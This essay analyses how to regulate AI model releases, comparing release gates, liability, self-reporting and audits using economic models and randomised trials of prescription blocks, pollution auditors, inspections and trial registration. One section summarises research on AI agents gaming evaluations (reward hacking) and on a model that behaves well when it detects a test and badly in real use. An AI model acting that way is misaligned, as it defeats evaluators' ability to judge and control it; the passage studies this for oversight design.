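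For a catastrophe, L/c could be in the thousands, far above every threshold in the table. But a ratio that high also undermines the case for releasing models that pass. In the original example, 87 models pass and 1.5 of them are dangerous, so once L/c exceeds 57, it would be better to hold back the passing models too. With the test that catches only 20%, the limit is about 21. Someone who believes that one dangerous release would do as much harm as a thousand delays needs a much better test than either gate uses. The accuracy of AI tests in practice has to be measured.

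The 40% cancels out only because developers in the example hold back dangerous and safe models that fail the test at the same rate. If developers know more than the test shows and hold back 80% of the dangerous models that fail but 20% of the safe ones, the threshold rises to 10.9, because reporting now stops most of the dangerous models the gate would stop and delays few of the safe ones. If the dangerous models are also the most profitable, developers might hold back 20% of the dangerous models that fail and 50% of the safe ones, and the threshold falls to 1.7. The threshold therefore depends on what developers know and whether they have a reason to act on it.

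### When a developer can't pay for the harm

Both matters are central to the standard economic model of accidents, which Shavell (1983) set out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. The paper compares two ways of making companies careful. Under liability, a company chooses how much care to take and pays damages if it causes harm. Under regulation, it must meet a standard of care before it can operate, which makes the standard a hard gate.

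A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the probability that someone sues after an accident and y is what the company owns. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of a lawsuit, a company expects to pay at most $30,000 for an accident that does $100,000 of harm, so it spends too little on care. The regulator's weakness is ignorance. It knows the average harm but not each company's, and the single standard it sets is too strict for the safest companies and too loose for the most dangerous.

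In Shavell's example, harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability works better than regulation when companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, and also at $70,000 and 65%. At $60,000 and 50%, regulation works better. In the first two cases it is best to use both, and the regulator can then relax its standard because fear of damages makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. In the first case, the required spending on care falls from $86.12 to $70. In the third case, the fear is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing.

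A biological attack could do far more harm than any developer could pay for, so it belongs to the third case. Khan objected that damages come too late. In Shavell's model, the prospect of paying them may also be too small to change what the developer does beforehand. But the model favours liability over gates for harms that a large developer could pay for and victims could trace, such as a faulty product that loses customers money, especially if AI models differ so much that no single pass mark suits them all.

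*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence, considers the extreme case of the payment problem, in which nobody is alive to pay after an extinction. It proposes that the leading developer deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deployment. The developer would lose the deposit for an action that can occur before any catastrophe, such as deploying without an independent safety certificate. The larger the deposit, the more valuable a system must be for the developer to profit from deploying it and losing the money. This is weaker than a hard gate because a developer that expects a large enough gain could still release the system.

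Chen reaches a compatible result for AI products. Liability can produce the right amount of research into ordinary risks, but not into reducing extreme ones. Direct limits can work better for extreme risks.

### Trying a model on a few users first

The companies in Shavell's basic model know how dangerous they are. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that developers are sincerely more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a release would earn $5 million, and the regulator expects it to do $10 million of harm but the developer expects only $1 million. The developer will go ahead even if it can pay for all the harm and knows it will have to. A tax set in advance would have to be adjusted to each developer's beliefs, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried.

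The proposed solution is a gate with two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it caps the number of users, studies what happens, and then either approves the algorithm for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the scheme works even when developers can't pay for all the harm. Its advantage over a tax is limited to the size of the trial, which a tax fails to set correctly. At the second stage the best tax gives the same result as the gate, because the regulator can take all the revenue from a harmful product, which has the same effect as banning it.

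The paper's conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. It measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the optimistic developers are right, the same policy holds back good products. It also assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users. That is reasonable for political polarisation, but a trial with a thousand users offers little protection if one of them can use the model to build a weapon.

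The conclusions of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* have also changed. The 2023 version, revised in January 2024, found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that compulsory testing plus liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. Both versions require testing but differ on whether to combine it with approval or liability, so this literature has not settled that choice.

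A trial is useful only if someone can end it. In the worked example, a dangerous model does its full damage once released. If withdrawing it would prevent half the loss, blocking its release is worth half as much, and the threshold doubles to 5.4. Once the weights are published, the model can't be withdrawn. Guerreiro and colleagues' scheme then reduces to one decision: allow the release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise.

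In the intermediate case, a regulator can reverse a release at a cost. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose harm shows only in use, and finds that a regulator should sometimes commit not to revisit its decision. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation, and concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it. In that paper's model, learning continues after release and withdrawal remains possible, so the conclusion applies poorly to open weights.

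Early access can also reduce the harm itself. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who use the same AI to search for flaws in the bank's software. The bank has to repair every flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one. Giving the bank the model first lets it remove some flaws before the attacker starts, and liability for a breach gives it a reason to work quickly. In the paper's main case, full liability is best if the head start is long enough, but the losses from delaying everyone else's access can make a shorter head start with partial liability the better choice.

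### Why self-reporting needs audits

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) make the best economic case for self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose 20 of 100 companies break a rule, an inspector examines each company with a probability of 10%, and the penalty is $10 million. An offender then pays $1 million on average. If offenders can instead confess and pay a fixed $1 million, breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, so the same 20 companies break it, but they confess. The inspector has to examine only 10% of the other 80, or 8 companies instead of 10, which makes enforcement less expensive without weakening deterrence.

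The saving from self-reporting depends on inspections. The penalty for a reported breach equals the probability of an inspection multiplied by the penalty for an unreported breach. If that probability is zero, reporting carries no penalty, and neither the rule nor the reporting requirement deters anyone. In this model, a law without compulsory audits, such as SB 53, would deter a breach only through the chance that someone discovers it in another way.

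Unlike most of what AI developers publish, the reports in Kaplow and Shavell's model are admissions that a company broke a rule. A system card usually describes how the developer kept its rules. In the model, a company that admits nothing can still be examined. The result therefore supports a duty to report incidents, such as the 15-day rule in the AI Kill Switch Act, much better than it supports letting developers vouch for themselves.

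The same reasoning may explain a figure like the 40%. A developer holds back a failed model when the profit from releasing it is less than the expected penalty. More audits or larger fines would raise the share of failed models held back. But a fine can't exceed what the developer owns, so Shavell's problem applies again to the biggest risks.

### What developers submit and what they show

The worked example fixes the number of dangerous candidates at 5, but a gate could change that number. If developers withheld two of the five because of the gate, the test would catch 2.1 of the other three, and the gate would prevent 4.1 dangerous releases in total. Its records would include only the 2.1 rejections, so counting rejections can understate its effect. A gate could also discourage safe submissions, and those losses would be just as hard to see.

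*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can run public experiments before deciding whether to submit the product, which the regulator can then veto. When the experiments are short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies, whose experiments cost less, and most of the products it wrongly rejects come from small ones. When the experiments are long, the pattern reverses. Pre-release tests of AI tend to be short compared with drug trials, so the first pattern, which newcomers fear, seems more relevant. A single error rate averaged across large and small companies would hide this pattern.

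In Carpenter and Ting's formal model, experiments are public, but a developer may be able to hide a bad result. Suppose a developer runs the test three times, with independent errors, and submits the model if it passes at least once. The gate then stops about 1.7 dangerous models instead of 3.5, and delays only 0.1 safe ones instead of 9.5. Developers would have little reason to object to such a gate, but it would miss two dangerous models in three. A 2014 draft of Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* allows for this kind of strategic withholding.

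The published version, Henry and Ottaviani (2019), contains the strongest theoretical argument here for leaving the decision to the developer. In its model, a company pays for research to persuade an evaluator whose interests differ from its own. When the research is expensive enough, society does best if the company decides. An evaluator that doesn't pay for the tests has little reason to stop asking for more, and the company may drop a good product rather than keep paying. For AI, the argument's strength depends on what a test costs compared with the possible harm. It is stronger for a minor chatbot update than for a model that might help with a biological attack.

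Some false alarms would remain even with cheap tests and full cooperation. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies a regulator that can observe how a system behaves but not the data or training behind it. The regulator's rules can shut out some compliant companies because it can't observe anything that distinguishes them from non-compliant ones. Giving the regulator more access would help, but a stricter pass mark would not.

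### Effort spent on passing the test

In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff assume that tests are unbiased and that a company can't anticipate them. But AI developers often know roughly what a safety test will contain, and may improve a model's score without making the model much safer. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which AI agents shift effort toward what an evaluator measures and away from what it doesn't. Measuring more helps in that case. The paper also conjectures, without proof, that a capable enough agent could make its work harder to assess, and do so faster than anyone could improve the assessment.

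If developers behave in the same way, the test's catch rate could gradually fall as they train against it. A drop from 70% to 20% would raise the threshold from 2.7 to 9.5. A hard gate may speed up the decline, because passing is worth more when failure blocks a launch.

The model under test might also behave strategically. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simple game between an evaluator and an AI that may have harmful aims. If the AI can tell a test from real use, it behaves well in the test and badly afterwards, so the gate is useless. If it can't, it has to behave the same way in both. If it then misbehaves with probability m on each occasion, and one lapse in testing blocks its release, the probability that it passes a single test and misbehaves in its first real use is m(1 − m), which is at most 25%. With 200 tests, the maximum is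 about 0.2%. But a released model has many chances to misbehave, so even a small m could matter.

A low standard can also change what other companies do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system that shares revenue with a second company, which adapts the system for a market. A weak safety requirement on the second company alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement would, because the developer can do less and rely on the safety work its partner is required to do. A requirement at or above the safety level the companies would have reached without regulation can't backfire in this way. A coauthor cautions in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't evaluate any existing law or show whether audits, liability or another instrument would work best.

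### The checker in the models

The models differ in how skilled the checker is, but their assumptions about the checker's honesty are mostly similar. None of the models below includes an auditor who falsifies results to please the company paying them, though field researchers have found such auditors.

| Model | What the checker wants | What the checker can see |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | To report every result truthfully | A test that misses 30% of dangerous models and fails 10% of safe ones |
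| Shavell | The lowest total of harm and spending on care | The average risk, but not each company's |
| Kaplow and Shavell | The greatest benefit to society | The truth, whenever it examines someone |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | The greatest benefit to society | Public trial results, with starting beliefs that count as correct |
| Carpenter and Ting | To use its veto as it sees fit | Less than the company, apart from public experiments |
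| Henry and Ottaviani | Its own interests, which differ from the company's | Research that the company pays for |

An honest checker can still have bad incentives. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) considers a regulator that outsiders will judge once they know how the product turned out. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when it isn't waiting for new information. In the worked example, the regulator might tighten the test until it caught 80% of dangerous models but failed 30% of safe ones. On average, that would stop 0.5 more dangerous releases and delay 19 more safe ones, which is worthwhile only if L/c exceeds 38. A developer that decides for itself has the opposite bias, because it bears the cost of a delay but only part of the harm.

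Unequal treatment doesn't prove dishonesty. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator that learns about products while under political pressure, and argues that large companies can do better than small ones even if they have not captured the regulator.

At least one experiment has tested a formal model of this kind on people. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers could manipulate which sample they studied to win approval from participants playing evaluators. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. A laboratory game is very different from an AI release, but the result suggests that formal models are more reliable for predicting how developers will respond to a gate than how well anyone will run it.

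## Randomised trials of hard stops, auditors and inspections

Comparing organisations that have gates with those that don't is a weak test of what a gate does. A hospital that blocks dangerous prescriptions may also be more careful in other ways, so its patients might have done better than other hospitals' patients even without the block. Random assignment removes this problem because chance decides who faces the block. Nobody appears to have tried it with AI releases, but researchers have with prescriptions, pollution audits and inspections.

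### A block on a dangerous prescription

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Hospital ordering software can warn clinicians who prescribe the pair, but they ignore many such warnings, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

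Between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested a stronger measure at two Philadelphia medical centres. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. For one group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". The other group worked as before, with a pharmacist warning them about the combination. The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

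The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these set off an alert. With the block, 111 of 194 alerts succeeded (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) in the other group. At the other group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded, so the block seems to have changed about 85 orders.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed urgent treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed. The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the block was so obviously effective that leaving half the clinicians with only the pharmacist's warning would be unethical.

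Strom described the interaction between these drugs as one of the very few that research has shown to matter. Even so, the gate produced false alarms, because some patients need both drugs. The two hospitals later relied on a call from a pharmacist. About 300 of their patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as in the treatment of HIV.

The block changed about 21 orders for each delay that the researchers found. It did more good than harm if the average changed order prevented more than 1/21 as much harm as the average delay caused. We can't tell from the trial whether it did, because the main outcome was what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. The board could identify four patients whose treatment was late, but nobody could identify a patient who would have bled without the block. A regulator that reviews an AI gate case by case would have the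 same difficulty, because it would hear complaints from the owners of delayed products but couldn't identify the people who would have been harmed without the gate.

Strom's block was a gate with waiver, and the clinician held the waiver. The nuisance, which Norman advised designers to keep small, was deliberate here because an easy waiver would have turned the block back into a warning. The gate failed both because clinicians still reordered the drug after 43% of the blocks and because some patients who needed it had to wait.

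A stricter design prevents the person who wants to proceed from waiving the stop. In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research on hard stops, which they defined as alerts that either prevent an action altogether or require a third party to override them. Strom's block narrowly fails to meet that definition, as would an AI gate that the developer's own executives could waive. According to TechTarget, one of the reviewed studies linked staff's acceptance of hard stops to how rarely they appeared. That is mildly encouraging for AI, since a release gate would interrupt a developer a few times a year rather than several times a shift. The reviewers still called for "diligent assessment of possible harms" and for testing with the system's users.

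A more recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, covers 69 studies of alerts, most of which interrupt the prescriber. Almost all the studies found better prescribing, and most of those that reported on patients' health also found a benefit. Besides Strom's trial, the reviewers single out an alert designed to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Infections at the site of the operation increased after the hospital introduced it. If the alert caused the increase, a hard stop enforcing the same rule could have caused a larger one, because more surgeons would have followed the rule. The review is better evidence for interrupting people than for blocking them, since an alert can interrupt a prescriber and still let the order through.

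### Who pays the auditor

Software can check a prescription against a list of drugs, but most gates and all audited reports depend on a person to state the result honestly. The best experiment on whether people do so took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

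Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, although the rules looked strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

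Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of the plants, chosen at random, they made four changes over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
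- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reported reading with one a second team took at the same outlet or chimney soon afterwards.

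The legal limit for fine particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of that limit. The last two rows cover all the air and water pollutants and come from the paper's regression estimates, so they are approximate.

| Readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particles just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
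| Particles just below the limit, on re-measurement | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| All pollutants over the limit, on re-measurement | 44% | 39% |

Under the old system, auditors had apparently been making up results that looked legal but not suspiciously good. They reported only about a third as many violations as the second team found. The new system raised this to about 86%, although readings still clustered just below the limit. A hard gate does little good if it relies on dishonest audits. With the old audits, it would have let through most of the readings that broke the limit.

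Duflo and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that hired them directly.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall was only 0.11 standard deviations.

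The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When an inspection found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest report was therefore much more likely to bring these penalties on a very dirty plant than on one slightly over the limit. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which reports deter nobody unless they can lead to a penalty. For AI, it suggests that better audits would reduce harm mainly where someone is willing to act on a bad result.

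The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail alone. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no re-checks could keep the money or share it with the plant. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, plants could still prefer lenient ones. Some separate evidence supports the bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the season the bonus began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

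Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. Customers also choose the tester in many privately run vehicle inspections, and AI developers typically commission their own audits. Anthropic has suggested that agencies assign the best evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, which would adopt one of the four changes made in the Gujarat trial. The trial supports random assignment as part of a package with separate funding and re-checks, but not as a substitute for them.

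Some weaknesses remained after the reform. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and turn them off afterwards. Under both systems, roughly three plants in ten filed no report in a given year, though some of these had closed or disputed that they had to file. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges doing the re-checks might have started colluding with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but this estimate rests on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

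### More inspections

The same team tested whether more inspections would improve compliance, also in Gujarat and at about the same time. The regulator doubled its rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these plants complied only slightly more than the others.

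Duflo and colleagues argue that the extra inspections had a small effect because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it expected to pollute most. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received less than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the small effect of the extra inspections comes directly from the experiment. The regulator also had poor information about plants, so even its own choices could have been better.

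Random inspections seem to have done more good in California, where the workplace safety regulator used a lottery to choose some firms in high-injury industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar, uninspected firms, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

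This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trials. Levine (2012) told Congress that the analysis was like that of a clinical trial, but a US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rates its causal evidence as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the full list of firms in the lottery, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms that the lottery had picked, and the comparison group may include a few of these. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall.

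The study counted injuries through workers' compensation claims, and the total cost of these claims fell more steeply than their number. This suggests that inspected firms did not simply discourage workers from claiming without becoming any safer. That would probably have removed mostly minor claims, so the number would have fallen more steeply than the cost.

According to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, the researchers estimated that extending random inspections across the United States would save about $6 billion. Toffel also said that mandatory random inspections were a better investment than voluntary compliance programs. The study compared inspections with no inspections and did not test a voluntary program, so it can't directly support his claim.

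The results in Gujarat and California may differ because the extra inspections added less to existing oversight in Gujarat. The regulator there was already visiting its worst suspects often, so many of the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, went to plants where there was little to find. The comparison firms in California had gone at least two years without an inspection, so the study measured something closer to the effect of a first visit. If so, an AI regulator would gain more from starting to check a developer that nobody examines than from doubling the checks on one that outsiders already examine closely.

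### From prescriptions to model releases

Of this evidence, the incentives in Gujarat are the most likely to apply to AI. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who depended on a factory, and a model launch is worth far more than an environmental permit. But AI evaluation is a small field, and Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets may have more reason to protect their reputations. They add that recent American financial history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

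The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. Each trial dealt with frequent events that someone could check against a known answer. Software can detect whether an order contains both drugs, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney again. Safety tests for frontier models often have no agreed answer to check against. Frontier releases are also few, and the harms people fear most from them are rare.

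A rough calculation shows how much this matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, a and b, at the usual 5% level of significance, a trial needs about

7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

cases in each group. Strom's success rates of 57% and 14% would have needed about 15 alerts per group, ignoring repeated alerts for the same clinician. In the earlier worked example, 1.5% of all the models that developers wanted to release were dangerous and got past the hard gate, compared with 3.6% under reported compliance. Detecting that difference would take about 880 models per group. If five developers each prepared ten models a year, the trial would last about 35 years, and it would work only if every dangerous release revealed itself.

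Randomised trials are more feasible for evaluators than for release decisions. A regulator could assign evaluators at random, have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests, and plant known flaws in some models to see which evaluators report them. Such a trial would draw on hundreds of test results instead of a handful of releases. It would measure whether evaluators find and report flaws, but not whether a gate prevents a catastrophe.

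Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial by Levine, Johnson and Toffel of a federal program aimed at the most hazardous workplaces, with injury rates two to four times the national average. An AI regulator could likewise draw lots only among the models that worried it most, and the experiment would still be random.

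## Comparisons between rules that block and rules that ask

Governments rarely assign rules at random, so most evidence on gates comes from comparing countries, periods or kinds of paperwork under different rules. The closest comparison comes from clinical trials. Medical journals made registration a gate by refusing to publish unregistered trials, while US law required researchers to post results but regulators did little when they failed to.

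### A gate on registering trials

If researchers publish only the trials that went well, a treatment looks better than it is. Public registration helps because anyone can see that a trial took place and ask what happened to its results. The US National Library of Medicine opened the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. Federal law already required some trials to be registered, mainly those testing drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions.

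The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) then added a gate. Its member journals would not consider publishing a trial that began recruiting on or after July 1, 2005 unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling anyone. Trials that had begun recruiting earlier had to be registered by September 13 of that year.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the registry's records before and after that deadline. The total rose 73%, from 13,153 on May 20 to 22,714 on October 11, with most of the increase in the weeks around September 13. The number of organisations registering trials nearly tripled, from 667 to 1,969.

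Registrations peaked around the journals' deadline, and *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found a peak in a Japanese registry at the same time. Safety problems with the drugs Paxil and Vioxx had also recently made the public want more information about trials, but public concern doesn't explain the timing of these peaks.

The rule also covered far more trials than the law did. The law required no registration for trials outside the application process of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and companies' records of such trials rose from 77 to 1,348. Some of the growth therefore came from the rule's wider scope, and a law with the same scope might have produced part of it. But companies' records of trials inside the FDA process also rose, from 2,010 to 3,516. The law already applied to some trials of this kind, so the rule probably led companies to register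 some that they should have registered anyway.

Part of the increase was also a one-time effect, because the September deadline made researchers register a backlog of older trials. After the peak, registrations in Japan fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. The 73% increase is good evidence that researchers respond to a gate, but it overstates how much a gate raises registrations in a normal year.

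### What the gate let through

Registering a trial is useful only if the record is informative. One field is for the primary outcome, the main effect a trial is designed to measure. If researchers don't name it in advance, they can later emphasise whichever result looks best. The registry let companies leave this field blank, and they did in 24% of the 2,670 treatment trials they registered between the two dates. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues also read 657 of the completed entries, all from the ten largest drug companies, and judged 17% of them vague.

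Another field, for the name of the treatment, was compulsory. The registry's staff could reject a blank, but the law didn't specify how informative an entry had to be, so a company could write "investigational drug". In May, 120 of Merck's 132 drug and vaccine records had an uninformative entry in this field, but by October only 1 of 184 did. The law had not changed between those months, but ICMJE (2005) had said that editors would treat a registration as inadequate if fields were missing or uninformative. Merck may have been responding to the editors or to public criticism.

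Software can detect a blank field in a trial registration, but someone has to read the entry to check whether its content is adequate. Zarin and colleagues concluded that registration alone is a poor indicator of whether a sponsor is following the registration policy. An AI release gate has the same two kinds of check.

Some trials also got past the gate. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten leading journals were unregistered, and another in which 39% of published trials more generally were unregistered. Not every journal had adopted the rule, so some of these trials got through because of weak enforcement and others never faced a gate. A researcher whom one journal turned down could try another. A developer facing a national gate on AI releases has fewer alternatives, though it might release first in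 another country.

### A law that asks for results

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of the last participant's final check for the primary outcome. Regulations that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and allowed the FDA to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of them, and on time for 40.9%. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018. It was lowest for trials sponsored by the US government, at 31.4%.

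The researchers estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. They found no record that the agency had fined anyone or taken any other enforcement action under the new regulations. An FDA analyst told them that the agency wanted "to achieve voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action".

The timing of the reports suggests that the deadline had some effect even without fines. Sponsors, especially companies, submitted many more results as the due date approached. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than universities and government bodies to leave it unreported. A fine that grew each day would have given them a reason to report overdue results.

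Compliance was also poor under a similar European rule, which Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) studied in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*. DeVito and colleagues give the compliance rate as 49.5%. Compliance was far lower where the request to report had no legal force. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1.6% of the universities' trials met the World Health Organization's standard for reporting. About nine in ten had no results on the registry, and US law covered only four of those trials. Universities also reported less often than companies where the law did apply, so the law does not explain the whole gap between 1.6% and 40.9%.

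*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* gives newer figures, from 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of these trials before they started, posted summary results in a registry for 46%, and published articles on 69%.

The order fits the idea that people comply when they get something they need in return. Researchers want to publish articles, and the journals made registration a condition of publication. But posting results takes much more work than registering a trial, and US law did not require results from every trial in the sample. Either difference could explain much of the gap between 64% and 46%.

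All this is evidence against a reporting duty that nobody enforces. It is weaker evidence against reporting backed by real penalties, because the FDA had apparently never imposed one. DeVito and colleagues expect compliance to improve only when regulators routinely impose fines, which fits Kaplow and Shavell's model.

However, they also found that the sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly 12 times the odds of reporting on time that the smallest sponsors had, after adjustment for other differences. Frontier AI developers are few, and most are large. If experience and a compliance department explain the difference, those developers might comply with a reporting rule more often than the average trial sponsor does.

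However, DeVito and colleagues could count the missing reports only because the registry listed the trials and their completion dates. They now run a website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. A similar website for AI safety tests would need a registry of the tests that developers had planned. Such a registry would also make failures harder to hide, because the developer in the earlier example, who ran a test three times and submitted the model after one pass, would have had to list all three runs.

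### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Both the European Union and the United States require approval before a company can sell a high-risk medical device, so comparing them can show how two gates differ, but not what happens without one. In the United States the FDA decides, while in Europe a private organisation called a notified body certifies that the device complies with EU law. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which one notified body described itself as "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer". That body's position resembles that of the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment.

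Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed new heart, bone and nerve devices that entered the European market between 2005 and 2010. The study covered 309 devices, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*. The United States also approved 206 of them, and 63% of those reached Europe first. Devices that Europe approved first had nearly three times the rate of later safety alerts and recalls.

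24x7 Magazine questioned why an earlier European approval should make a device worse if the FDA eventually approved it too. The American process may have led manufacturers to correct faults before the first sale. Alternatively, companies with weak evidence may have chosen to apply first in Europe, and their devices might have caused trouble under either system. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody assigned the devices to a market, so it doesn't show that the American gate kept dangerous devices out.

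Alerts and recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because someone has to notice a fault and announce it. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes British data in which manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. Devices are unlikely to have become 12 times as dangerous in four years, so most of the increase probably reflects better reporting. When the researchers behind those data asked manufacturers about 192 devices with official alerts, only four supplied the information.

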